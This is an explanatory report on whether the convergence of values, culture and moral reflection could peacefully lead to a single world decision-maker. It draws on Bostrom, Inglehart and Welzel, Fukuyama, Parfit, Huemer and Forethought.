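# Convergence of values and culture as a peaceful route to a single world decision-maker

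## What a single world decision-maker is and how agreement could create one

A single world decision-maker, or singleton, is a world order with one decision-making agency at its highest level. The term "singleton" comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Such an order could begin with conquest, or with a technological lead so large that nobody could challenge its owner. It could also begin with agreement, if the peoples of the world came to want the same things and a common authority grew out of their shared values.

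The idea is much older than the term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), the poet Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that all human beings share one purpose, the full development of their intellect, and that a humanity with one purpose needs one ruler to direct it. Dante took the common purpose as given, while modern versions of the claim treat it as something that history, argument or technology might still produce. They often still infer, as he did, that a common goal requires a common authority, and much of the dispute is about whether that inference is sound.

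### Two powers, many possible forms

Bostrom's agency would at least be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could take different forms, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. In a companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom also includes a stable alliance of leading powers and a moral code that spreads through the whole population and provides for its own enforcement.

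People under a single decision-maker can still differ from one another. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, where millions of people pursue largely unrelated goals under one set of laws. It might only guarantee security and otherwise go unnoticed. The definition depends more on how far its control extends than on how it governs, so a government of the whole Earth would not meet it if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge that government.

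Bostrom thinks such an agency might be worth having because it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. The main danger is that a bad agency would ruin all of civilization, since no rival state would be left to overtake it, intervene or take in its refugees.

### World governments, dominant states and cooperation

World government is the most familiar kind of single world decision-maker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as all of humankind under one common political authority, and cites minimum features listed by the international lawyer Richard Falk: compulsory settlement of disputes by a third party under law, disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature that can enforce its acts, and some centralized leadership. Assadi's paper on whether competition or choice will shape the long-term future,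 *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, instead builds on Max Weber's definition of the state and defines a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere.

A superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules would be a single decision-maker without being a government in the ordinary sense. A world government could also be too weak to count as a single decision-maker. The philosopher John Rawls, following Immanuel Kant, feared that a world government might rule over a fragile empire full of civil strife. A government in that condition would lack the power to put down threats to its supremacy.

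A dominant state differs from a single world decision-maker because it can win most of its disputes and still be unable to stop other states from arming, allying against it or catching up. Campbell Craig's *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes a school of thought that wanted the United States to run the world in place of any international authority. Craig argues against this view by pointing to the Iraq war, which emboldened hostile states and groups to defy the United States and led allies to doubt American competence.

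Independent states can achieve a lot by cooperating closely, even with no agency above them. Assadi's small-scale model is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which in the 1970s limited its licences, divided the water into numbered spots, assigned them by lot and had each boat move along one spot a day. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Among states, the campaign to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer worked in a similar way. The European Union goes much further, because its members have given real powers to common institutions. But they still make their own decisions on defence, and Craig points out that the Union could do nothing to keep Britain out of the Iraq war.

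On 4 December 2026, governments at the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, again postponed a decision on a charge for ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which would be the first global carbon fee on the industry. According to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), most countries backed the core design and a handful blocked progress. Taxation is one of Bostrom's examples of control, and here cooperation stopped short of it. Most of the world's governments favoured the outline of a tax, but they had no agency that could levy it.

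Members of the present order can also leave it. A presidential memorandum of January 2026, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ordered the United States to withdraw from 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it, including the UN's framework convention on climate change.

The border between cooperation and government is blurred. Assadi gives the example of the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. By Weber's definition, it is unclear whether that was one state or thirteen, and a worldwide confederation of the same kind would be just as hard to classify.

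### Two routes by agreement

Bostrom describes two ways agreement could produce a single decision-maker. The first is convergence, in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals. Those values and everyone who holds them would then form an "agency" in his broad sense. The second is the spread of a single self-enforcing moral code, whose followers favour one another and so give outsiders a reason to join. People who join for that reason need not have shared values beforehand. Bostrom requires only that the code be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society.

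He discusses the convergence route in two sentences and does not argue that it is likely. He thinks some single decision-maker will probably form eventually, but this is not a forecast of moral agreement. His opinion rests mainly on other grounds, above all the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies.

There is also a gap between convergence and the definition of a single decision-maker. Identical values alone would not let eight billion people fix a tax rate or settle a border. In the companion paper, Bostrom accepts that any single decision-maker needs some mechanism or decision procedure to solve its internal coordination problems. On a strict reading, then, agreement gives people a motive to build an institution, but somebody still has to build it. On a more generous reading, agreement is what matters, because agents who truly wanted the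 same outcome would set up a procedure whenever they needed one. The strict reading better fits the two powers in the definition, because both are capacities to act and agreement alone confers neither.

### Four things that can converge

Writers on this subject often move from one kind of sameness to another without noticing. Four need separate treatment.

Shared culture means having the same products, media, languages, institutions or styles, and its spread is called cultural homogenization. It can spread without any deeper agreement. Two families may own the same phones and watch the same films but disagree about whether a daughter may choose her own husband. Laws can also be similar without deeper agreement. Assadi notes that very different countries have similar rules on human cloning, which may reflect common values or may reflect officials reading each other's drafts.

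Shared values are common views of what is good, right or important. Values converge when the differences between groups' views shrink over time, and diverge when those differences grow. People can agree on many goals without sharing the same underlying values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity will come to agree about what makes a future good, observes that people with very different outlooks all favour health, wealth and autonomy, and attributes much of this agreement to the usefulness of those goods for almost any aim. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only the satisfaction of preferences matters will both vote for a hospital, but they would build very different lives if they had the technology to reshape a life completely.

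People share factual beliefs when they agree about how the world works. In Forethought's example, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences, and better evidence could resolve their disagreement without changing what either of them cares about. If many political disputes arise this way, humanity's values are already more similar than they appear. But people who agree on every fact can still want opposite things.

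Shared identity is the sense of belonging to one group whose members owe each other something. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that a world government would need far more social cohesion than existed in the mid-twentieth century, and that without it such a government could rule only by authoritarian means. Shared values do not automatically create a shared identity. For example, two nations that value self-government equally may each refuse a common ruler for that reason.

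These four can strengthen one another. A common language makes it easier to exchange evidence, and long exchange may build trust. But this causal claim needs its own evidence, which a count of global brands or English speakers does not provide.

### What "peaceful" means

The political scientist Karl Deutsch, quoted by E-International Relations, defined peaceful change as the resolution of social problems, normally through institutions, "without resort to large-scale physical force". In this report, "peaceful" means without such force or the threat of it, both in creating a world authority and in maintaining it. An order is still peaceful if police arrest a smuggler, but not if an army subdues a holdout, meaning a state or group that refuses an arrangement nearly all others have accepted.

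Economic pressure counts as peaceful under this distinction, though it may leave little room for free choice. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that before the 2025 shipping vote, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee. Governments then postponed the decision for a year. Agreement reached under such pressure is poor evidence that anyone's values have changed.

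Forethought lists cases in which people came to sincerely hold a belief after outside pressure to adopt it. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after defeat in the Second World War. Some of the agreement visible today is therefore a result of force and cannot simply be credited to peaceful convergence.

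Deutsch's work also suggests that convergence could lead to peace without producing a single world decision-maker. He studied what he called security communities, groups whose members have enough sense of community to be reasonably certain that they will settle their disputes peacefully over a long period. The members can be fully independent states. Koschut (2014), in *Regional order and peaceful change*, quotes Deutsch's view that the world was not ready for a merger of national governments and could at best hope for communities of this looser kind.

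### The steps of the claim

The claim that convergence could peacefully produce a single world decision-maker needs four things to be true:

1. Differences in values between the world's peoples shrink.
2. They shrink far enough that what remains does not block a common authority.
3. People turn the values they share into joint decisions that bind everyone.
4. The arrangement holds against dissent without conquest.

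Trends in survey answers can help show whether people's differences are shrinking, but little else about how agreement could create a single decision-maker. It is harder to say how far those differences must shrink. Forethought imagines two moral views that both support curing easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty, but eventually have no further goals in common. However, Forethought is asking whether people will converge on the best possible future, which requires much more agreement than consenting to a common authority does. Citizens of existing states disagree about a great deal and still obey the same parliament.

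Assadi argues that a group whose members share one goal has no collective action problem in the strict sense, because nobody gains by letting the others do the work. Members would still have trouble sharing information and overseeing common work, and he acknowledges that these problems might be serious enough to leave a world with one shared goal uncoordinated.

Bostrom's definition requires a world authority to be supreme, and one well-armed country that refused to join could prevent that. Assadi finds it much easier to imagine nearly all countries joining a world government voluntarily than all of them, and even a few holdouts can be dangerous. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

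The probabilities of the steps also multiply, so someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance if the earlier ones succeed should give the whole claim about 24 percent. If any step failed, this route would fail, but a world authority could still arise by conquest, from fear of war, or as a bargain among peoples who continued to disagree.

Later sections test these steps. The main camps differ over which of them they regard as the obstacle:

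- Theorists of modernization hold that economic development and contact push societies toward similar values.
- Some moral philosophers expect careful reflection, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, to lead people to one morality.
- Others look to a political process, as Alexander Wendt does in the struggle for recognition and Robin Hanson in the merging of national elites.
- A newer line of thought is that AI systems could make the world's beliefs alike by informing and advising everyone.
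- Pluralists such as Michael Walzer answer that human values are lastingly diverse and that some cultures and religions can survive only with a degree of separation.
- Many realists in international relations doubt that sovereign states would give up their independence, whatever values they had in common.

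## The case that development and contact make societies alike

Modernization theory holds that economic development changes people's beliefs and values in roughly the same direction everywhere. If so, peoples who differ today should become more alike as they grow richer, without being forced to. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, trace the idea from Karl Marx to the sociologist Daniel Bell.

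The early theorists expected religion and ethnic tradition to die out, and many assumed that every society would come to resemble the modern West. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel dropped both assumptions and rebuilt the theory on surveys of ordinary people in dozens of countries. Their version is the strongest, though its claims are more modest than those of the original.

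### From new kinds of work to new values

Where incomes are low and there is no welfare state, people depend on their families for support in hard times and old age, and someone who breaks with their family, village or congregation has few other places to turn. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, argue that this dependence is why traditional cultures so harshly condemn divorce, homosexuality and abortion, which all seem to threaten the raising of children within the family.

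The first change comes with industrialization, when authority loses its religious basis as people leave farms for factories and bureaucracies grow. Inglehart and Welzel call this a shift from "traditional" values, which stress religion, obedience and national pride, to "secular-rational" ones. This shift does little for individual freedom. Industrial societies are hierarchical and centralized, and they have produced fascism and communism as well as democracy.

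The second change comes when most people work in services or with knowledge. These jobs require more judgment than routine factory work, so employers need highly educated staff, who become used to thinking for themselves. Meanwhile, rising incomes and the welfare state allow a generation to grow up taking survival for granted. The rules that protected the family lose their purpose and slowly relax. People move from "survival" values (order, economic security, conformity) to "self-expression" values (tolerance, participation, free choice). They then demand political rights to match, and a government that refuses increasingly harms its own economy, which depends on the people it is repressing.

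Economic collapse can reverse these changes. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) reports that it did so in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression, and in most of the Soviet successor states in the 1990s.

### Testing the idea on generations

Inglehart first proposed in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971) that values were changing between generations. He used surveys from six Western European countries to sort people by what they most wanted from politics. "Materialists" chose goals such as fighting rising prices and keeping order, while "postmaterialists" chose goals such as free speech and more say at work.

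In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, Inglehart (2008) bases the thesis on two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people give priority to their most pressing needs, so hungry people value food over self-expression. The socialization hypothesis is that people form their basic values before adulthood and mostly keep them. The values of a country that becomes rich therefore change slowly, as people who grew up poor die and people who grew up secure replace them.

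In 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, while postmaterialists were slightly ahead among those under 25. If people simply grew more materialist with age, this gap would not change society as a whole. To test whether they did, Inglehart followed each birth cohort for 35 years and found no overall shift toward materialism as the cohorts aged. Postmaterialism fell in bad economic times, especially when inflation was high, but then recovered. Across the six countries, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 postmaterialists were narrowly ahead.

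The forecast of a shift toward postmaterialist values did better than most social forecasts, but the shift then tapered off. People born after 1965 were no more postmaterialist than those born in the two decades before. Inglehart attributes this to stagnant real incomes, youth unemployment and cuts to the welfare state.

Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that younger cohorts scored higher because of their education, and that economic security in youth had no significant effect on people's later answers. The long cohort record cannot show whether they or Inglehart are right, because education and childhood security could both have lifelong effects. The later stall fits Inglehart's explanation somewhat better, because higher education kept expanding in Western Europe while the shift in values slowed. If education is the main cause, values in poor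 countries could change much sooner, because a poor country can build schools long before it can make its people economically secure.

### Welzel's sequence from resources to rights

In *Freedom Rising* (2014), Welzel extends the argument into a sequence he calls human empowerment. People first gain the means to act (action resources), namely money, knowledge and connections, which make freedom useful to them. They then come to value freedom (emancipative values) and press for laws that guarantee it (civic entitlements).

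Emancipative values put individual choice and tolerance above obedience to the group. In *Why the Future Is Democratic*, Welzel (2021) measures them with twelve survey questions, three on each of four themes: gender equality, independence for children, a public voice for citizens, and tolerance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. The answers give each person a score between 0 and 1.

Some of Welzel's most persuasive evidence comes from countries where the regime did not match the public's values. In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina, Chile, Czechoslovakia, South Africa and several others had governments far more autocratic than their peoples' values would suggest, and all of them later became democracies. To join the European Union, Hungary, Poland and Romania adopted more democracy than their publics' values supported, and Welzel thinks populist politicians later won elections by exploiting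 this mismatch.

Welzel concedes that the close correlation between values and regimes does not reveal what causes it, and that scholars dispute which comes first. Inglehart and Welzel report that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson concluded that development does not cause democracy and democracy does not cause growth, and traced both to lasting features of each country's history. Inglehart and Welzel reply that those features include culture, which surveys can measure directly. Culture may therefore still be a cause of democracy, but if each country's heritage stays fixed, it gives little reason to expect countries to grow alike.

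Societies can also move in the same direction while growing further apart. If one country's score for emancipative values rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while another's rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the gap between them widens from 0.2 to 0.3. Welzel expects emancipative values to rise in every region, but from different starting points and at different speeds. He also finds that a country's cultural zone has accounted for about 70 percent of the global variation in democracy in any given year since 1960.

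Gaps in values would close only if poorer countries kept developing and change slowed in richer ones, as the shift to postmaterialism did in Western Europe. The gaps are large. In Inglehart's figures, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists 55 to 1 in Pakistan, while postmaterialists led 5 to 1 in Sweden. Inglehart and Welzel write that the world "is not becoming homogeneous", because the trend toward self-expression appears mainly in rich societies. Their theory implies that a long period of uneven growth should push national values apart before it brings them together. Only repeated surveys can show whether values are diverging or converging.

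### Fukuyama's end of history

In *Have We Reached the End of History?* (1989), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested that Western liberal democracy might be the end point of humanity's ideological evolution. By "history" he meant the contest over the best form of society, so events would continue after history ended.

He took the thesis from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, as interpreted by Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who taught in Paris in the 1930s. On Kojève's reading, nobody could improve on the principles of liberty and equality after 1806, when Napoleon's victory at Jena carried the ideals of the French Revolution into Prussia. Later generations still had to abolish slavery, extend the vote and bring the rest of the world up to the level of its most advanced parts. Even the two world wars, in this view, spread the same principles further.

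Fukuyama thinks that ideas come first and that abundance then helps to stabilize them, and he rejects the claim that economic growth makes liberal politics inevitable. He observes that the defects of socialist economies had been obvious for thirty or forty years before China and the Soviet Union turned away from central planning in the 1980s. He concludes that material failure cannot explain the timing and that the leaders had changed their minds.

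This is a reasonable point about the 1980s, but it weakens the forecast. If leaders can adopt liberal reforms because they have changed their minds, their successors can drop those reforms for the same reason. China has since become far richer under one-party rule. Welzel describes the Chinese and Russian leaderships as promoting a rival account of modernity that keeps technology, wealth and military strength but leaves out freedom. He expects such campaigns to slow the rise of emancipative values but not stop it.

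### What contact has spread

Trade, empire, migration and broadcasting have made parts of culture more alike. A few languages and religions now span continents, often displacing local ones, and mass schooling has reached most of the world. Fukuyama pointed to colour televisions in China and to rock music in Prague, Rangoon and Tehran. Most of this is convergence in culture, which is weak evidence that values are converging. Some of it was not peaceful. Forethought mentions the long history of religious conversion by conquest, and Britain's pressure on other countries to give up slavery.

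Schooling is the best candidate for a deeper influence, since Inglehart and Welzel both give it a causal role. But similar schooling has not given people in different countries a common outlook. Inglehart and Welzel found that highly educated Americans were closer in basic values to less educated Americans than to highly educated Europeans.

Most non-democracies now pretend to be democracies, which, as Forethought remarks, would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. China's leaders call their country a democracy, and North Korea's official name includes the word. Supporters of convergence can fairly argue that rulers would not bother to fake something that neither their subjects nor their foreign partners valued. But people mean very different things by the word. Welzel reports that well over half of those surveyed around the world accept "people obey their rulers" as a description of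 democracy. Many governments and citizens have therefore adopted the word but not the value that liberal democrats attach to it.

### Three explanations of the agreement so far

Moral views on slavery, civil rights and the position of women have changed greatly, and much of the change has been toward liberal values. Forethought offers three possible explanations, each with different implications for the future.

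The agreement may come from a single period of liberal influence, and history could easily have gone differently. Modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialized first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. On this view, liberal influence is not guaranteed to continue, and values could converge again on whatever the next dominant power believes.

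Alternatively, liberal and egalitarian values may suit industrial and post-industrial economies, perhaps because societies that hold them grow faster. This explanation is closest to Inglehart and Welzel's view, and it predicts more convergence as long as poor countries keep developing along the same path. Forethought worries that the conditions that favoured liberal values might disappear after artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) if human labour no longer had economic value.

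How serious that would be depends on which part of the mechanism matters most. If governments no longer needed educated workers, they could repress them at little economic cost, so the pressure for democracy would weaken. Support for self-expression would be less affected, because under the scarcity hypothesis people who felt secure should still care about it whether or not they had jobs. But their security would depend on who controlled the wealth the machines produced.

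The last explanation is that globalization rewarded conformity, since countries with similar moral views find it easier to trade and to avoid war. Such agreement should last only as long as the rewards do. Eastern Europe is one example, and Welzel describes a broader one. From the early 1980s, Western governments tied aid to elections, and rulers in many countries introduced democratic constitutions that large parts of their populations had no deep attachment to. Many of those democracies have since weakened. But conformity can become sincere belief over time, as it did with the Mormon rejection of polygamy, so some of this agreement may last after the incentives end.

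All three can be partly true. Forethought concludes that none of them gives reason to expect continued moral progress, which is a stricter test than continued convergence. The second does support more convergence for some decades, as long as poor countries keep getting richer and people's work still matters to the economy.

### Similar states or one state

If the theory is right and every country becomes a prosperous liberal democracy, the result would be some two hundred similar states. Inglehart and Welzel treat the nation as the unit that modernizes and becomes democratic, and they do not predict that nations will merge. The closest their theory comes to this is the claim that industrial societies put less weight on national pride and more on cosmopolitanism, which might make people readier to share a government with foreigners. But emancipative values also make people critical of imposed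 authority, and they could easily see a distant world government that way.

Fukuyama's essay takes the phrase "universal homogeneous state" from Kojève and uses it for a type of state, though it sounds like a name for a world government. Such a state protects a universal right to freedom by law and governs with the consent of its people. Fukuyama sums it up as liberal democracy plus easy access to video recorders and stereos. Kojève thought the countries of postwar Western Europe were already states of this type. According to Fukuyama, their grandest common project was the Common Market. Kojève himself left teaching to work as an official of the European Economic Community.

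Fukuyama adds that in such a state the large conflicts are over and mainly economic activity remains, with no need for generals or statesmen. That might lower resistance to a common authority. It would also remove one of the oldest reasons for wanting one, since contented democracies that do not fear each other have little need for an authority above them to keep the peace.

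## The case that careful reflection leads to one morality

Modernization theory attributes shared values to people's living conditions, so the agreement it predicts should last only as long as those conditions do. Some moral philosophers hope for more lasting agreement. They think people who knew the facts and reasoned carefully would arrive at much the same morality, whatever values they started with. Nobody has ever reflected under ideal conditions, so the case depends on arguments about what would happen and on a particular interpretation of moral history.

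Assadi is interested in moral agreement because it would help people cooperate. He imagines a socialist and a conservative who each want to benefit the public by distributing political literature. Distribution may well be cheaper in bulk, but the two will not pool their money, because each wants the public to read something different. Two socialists would pool theirs and reach more readers. Disagreement can therefore stop even unselfish people from working together.

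### Facts, moral truths and idealized preferences

Assadi offers three arguments that people's unselfish preferences will become more alike. Each could succeed if the other two failed.

One argument is that many moral disputes are really about facts. A socialist and a conservative may both want ordinary people to prosper and disagree only about which policies achieve it. Longer study and better research tools should make social science more reliable and so narrow such disputes. Forethought extends the argument to errors of reasoning that people admit once someone points them out, and thinks advanced AI is well suited to correcting both factual mistakes and these errors. The argument assumes very little about the nature of ethics, but it applies only to disputes in which both sides already want the same thing.

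Another argument relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Assadi compares ethics with physics. Future people will probably understand physics very well, and if moral facts are similarly open to rational inquiry, people should come to understand those too. Their values would then converge for the same reason that physicists' beliefs do.

The remaining argument does not require moral facts. According to subjectivism, what is good or right depends on people's attitudes. A subjectivist can still distinguish the preferences someone has now from the preferences they would have after correcting their mistakes and thinking everything through. If these idealized preferences were the same for everyone, careful reflection would lead people to agree even without an independent moral truth to guide them. Assadi claims only that convergence is possible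 under subjectivism, and he accepts that subjectivism makes it less likely. There may be many ways to idealize a person's preferences and no correct one, or a single method may give different results for people who start with different values.

The phrase "the same preferences" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the desires of fully rational people would converge. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, points out that two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves have the same desire in Smith's sense, yet they may well fight over the cake. Sobel also observes that agreement can be thin, as when two people both want to listen to music, or thick, as when both want to hear the same Rolling Stones album very loud. Almost any two people agree on something if the description is vague enough, so a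 forecast of convergence means little until we know how specific the agreement is supposed to be.

### Parfit's Convergence Claim

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave one of the best-known defences of convergence. He ended his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* by remarking that ethics without religion is at a very early stage and concluding that "it is not irrational to have high hopes" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

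In the later *On What Matters*, Parfit turned the hope into a prediction. According to a reader's outline of the chapter, *Derek Parfit, On What Matters. Vol. 2. Ch 34, “Agreement”* (2013), he predicts that nearly everyone would have sufficiently similar moral beliefs if they all knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same moral concepts, had carefully considered the arguments and were free of distorting influences. His view depends heavily on this prediction because he thinks people recognize moral truths by intuition. If people's intuitions still conflicted under these ideal conditions, nobody would have much reason to trust their own.

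Parfit's main support for the prediction is a long list of reasons why people disagree now. They hold different religious and factual beliefs, favour their own interests and hate to admit mistakes. They use the word "ought" in different senses, or apply one principle differently in different circumstances, as monogamous and polygamous societies may do. They argue over borderline cases, such as the moral status of an embryo, while agreeing that it is wrong to kill innocent people. Some questions may have no definite answer. Parfit thinks that without these causes, little deep disagreement would remain. He also holds that people already agree enough about suffering, which is bad for the person who suffers and, when undeserved, bad from an impartial point of view too.

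The outline's author questions the phrase "distorting influence" because Parfit's examples include commitment to one's own beliefs. If a religious believer who hears every argument and keeps the faith counts as distorted for that reason alone, no amount of dissent could refute the prediction. The author also suspects that people agree about suffering only because of what the word means, since an experience that was not bad would hardly count as suffering. This is a good objection to Parfit's choice of example. Governments have to decide how much suffering to accept for the sake of other goods, and a shared belief that suffering is bad does not settle how much.

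Parfit also argued that the best versions of three rival traditions give the same verdicts on right and wrong. Kantians judge acts by universal principles, consequentialists by results, and contractualists by rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Baumann compares this with rival scientific theories that fit the same evidence equally well but explain it in incompatible ways. Some philosophers of science treat such cases as a reason to doubt that any of the theories describes reality. The comparison is awkward for Parfit, who believed in objective moral truths, but it matters much less for politics, because people who agree about which acts are wrong can live under one law without agreeing on why those acts are wrong.

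### Huemer's argument from moral history

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, starts from what actual societies have come to believe, whereas Parfit asks what ideal thinkers would believe. Huemer argues that humanity has moved toward liberalism for millennia, and fastest in the last two centuries. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes needless coercion and violence. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half were when he wrote.

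Huemer then tries to rule out explanations that do not involve moral truth. Genetic change is far too slow. Racial segregation laws in the United States ended in the 1960s, and nobody thinks the cause was racists having fewer children. Random cultural drift would not move attitudes to war, torture, slavery and women's suffrage in one direction, for centuries, in nearly every society. Separate economic causes for each change would require a coincidence. If slavery declined because it suited farming better than industry, something else must have made torture unattractive and votes for women popular at about the same time. He concludes that liberal values spread because they are correct.

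In Huemer's account, every society begins with badly mistaken values, but a few of its members are slightly less biased than the rest and can see a little past the norms of their time. John Locke, for example, argued in the seventeenth century that Christians should tolerate other religions, but he would not extend toleration to atheists. Reformers like Locke tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold influential positions, so they shift the norms somewhat, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. This account doesn't assume that moral facts directly cause people to change their values, or that anyone sees the whole truth. Huemer finds the same pattern in science. Ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois told different stories about how the land was made, while astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree about the age of the Earth.

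The elimination is the weak point because Huemer does not address modernization theory, which offers a single cause for many liberal changes. If security and education make people more tolerant in general, there is no coincidence to explain. He comes close to this theory when he considers two hypothetical genes. The first would make people liberal when they are comfortable, but he objects that aristocrats were comfortable and oppressed everyone else. The second would make people liberal when their society is prosperous, but he replies that humans have lived in prosperous societies too briefly for such a gene to evolve. These are fair replies to a genetic explanation, but they have less force against modernization theory. In that theory, people learn new values from their schooling, their work and the security they grow up with, and the people whom aristocrats used to oppress become able to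 press their own claims.

Forethought thinks such pressure explains a good deal of past progress, since mistreated groups protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens cannot do this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Huemer writes that it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. The treatment of animals may be one, since factory farming did not exist in 1900, though practice has worsened more than stated attitudes. Forethought also warns that people raised with modern values will naturally see history as progress toward them.

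Replying to Smith's claim that moral argument tends to bring people together, Sobel raises a further problem for any argument from history. Much past agreement came from force, religious authority, or speakers whose audience already shared their upbringing and vocabulary. To show that reason itself produces agreement, a historian would need a series of cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of good arguments. Huemer's trends do not show which agreements came about this way.

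Huemer's list of moral progress also includes decolonization, which suggests that moral agreement may not produce a common government. He says the British Empire collapsed because the British had a conscience, not because they lacked the power to defend it. If he is right, the spread of liberal values helped break up one of the largest political units in history and left many more sovereign states.

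### Why more reflection could divide people

Forethought doubts that most people with power would both converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good and act on it, even in fairly good conditions.

The paper first questions whether present moral agreement is good evidence that reflection would lead people to the same views. Much of that agreement concerns goods such as health and wealth, which serve almost any purpose, and people have so far done very little moral reflection. Two walkers who leave the same spot must still be close together after ten metres each, but a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart after a hundred miles. If each person's reflection were an independent random walk across a plane, the average distance between two people would grow with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart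 on average.

But reflection may not work like that. Walkers who can all see the same mountain may finish close together, and walkers who talk to each other do not choose their paths independently. The image shows that being close now is poor evidence of being close later, but whether people separate depends on whether anything draws them together, such as moral truth or the habit of answering each other's arguments.

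Forethought expects technology to widen the range of paths. Some people may leave their minds as they are while others alter theirs drastically, and they may consult AI advisers with different training and personalities. Such capable advisers could remove a lot of error. But politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and people may use AI in the same way.

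In Forethought's view, the difficulty remains even if moral realism is true, because the correct morality might strike most people as alien. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief automatically gives a person some motive to act on it. If so, people may avoid learning truths that would demand large sacrifices, as some now avoid lectures about giving to charity. If not, they may accept the truth and carry on as before. For example, few people buying a birthday present for their partner would change their plans because they suspected that endless ethical reflection would lead them to conclude they should spend the money on a stranger.

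Subjectivism has the opposite problem. It ties what a person ought to do closely to what that person wants, but people want different things. Forethought argues that ethics has too many "free parameters", open choices that neither logic nor evidence can settle. Even two classical utilitarians, who believe that the best future contains the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, would still need to agree on what pleasure is, which physical systems produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best.

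Suppose these two utilitarians control a computer that can support either a million contented minds or ten thousand ecstatic ones. One of them thinks an ecstatic life is worth 50 contented ones, so she values the ecstatic minds at 500,000 contented lives and chooses the million. The other thinks an ecstatic life is worth 200 contented ones, so he values the ecstatic minds at two million contented lives and believes her choice wastes half the value the computer could produce. They agree on every fact about the computer, and neither has miscalculated. A realist can say that at least one of them is wrong about how much an ecstatic life is worth. If subjectivism is correct, there may be nothing more for either to discover.

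More reflection might bring people closer to agreement on how to weigh values against each other, but how to reflect is also an open choice. People must decide how much to trust their first intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far to let an argument move them from their present views.

### Agreement without accuracy

This route to a single decision-maker depends on people agreeing, and they could set up a common authority as readily around a false morality as a true one. Forethought's warning that past convergence may have been on the wrong values is therefore a serious objection to hopes of moral progress, but not to this route.

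Forethought's point about motivation partly applies here. People will not build an institution around a shared belief that doesn't motivate them, even if it is true. But Forethought worries specifically that the truth might be too strange to act on, which matters less here because people could unite around a more appealing belief instead. Self-interest remains a problem in either case, as in the cake example.

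The free parameters matter much less at first. The two utilitarians could support the same courts, taxes and ban on private armies. They would disagree again if the authority had to decide how to use the computer or, on a larger scale, the resources of other planets. Similarly, agreement on means does little to settle what the best possible future is, but it might be enough to found a government, since people want security and health from governments whatever else they want. But they could withdraw their support once the government stopped serving their separate ends.

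The image of the walkers is fully relevant here because it concerns people's distance from each other rather than from the truth. If people do move apart as they reflect, a common authority might be easier to create now than after centuries of reflection, and later reflection could weaken the agreement on which that authority was founded.

Forethought also doubts the common compromise view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. It thinks shared human preferences are too weak to guide everyone to a very narrow target, so either something in the world draws all reflective beings to the same view or hardly anyone converges. Agreeing on a common authority requires much less convergence than agreeing on the best possible future, so ordinary human needs might be enough to bring people that far, even if they settle nothing about which experiences are best.

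### Moral trade

Full convergence may be unnecessary if people can bargain. Forethought puts more hope in a future where only some people, possibly a small minority, reach the correct moral view and then make deals with everyone else. Moral trade is an exchange in which at least one side aims to make the world better by its own standards. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie promises to stop littering, and both will think the world has improved without either having to change the other's mind.

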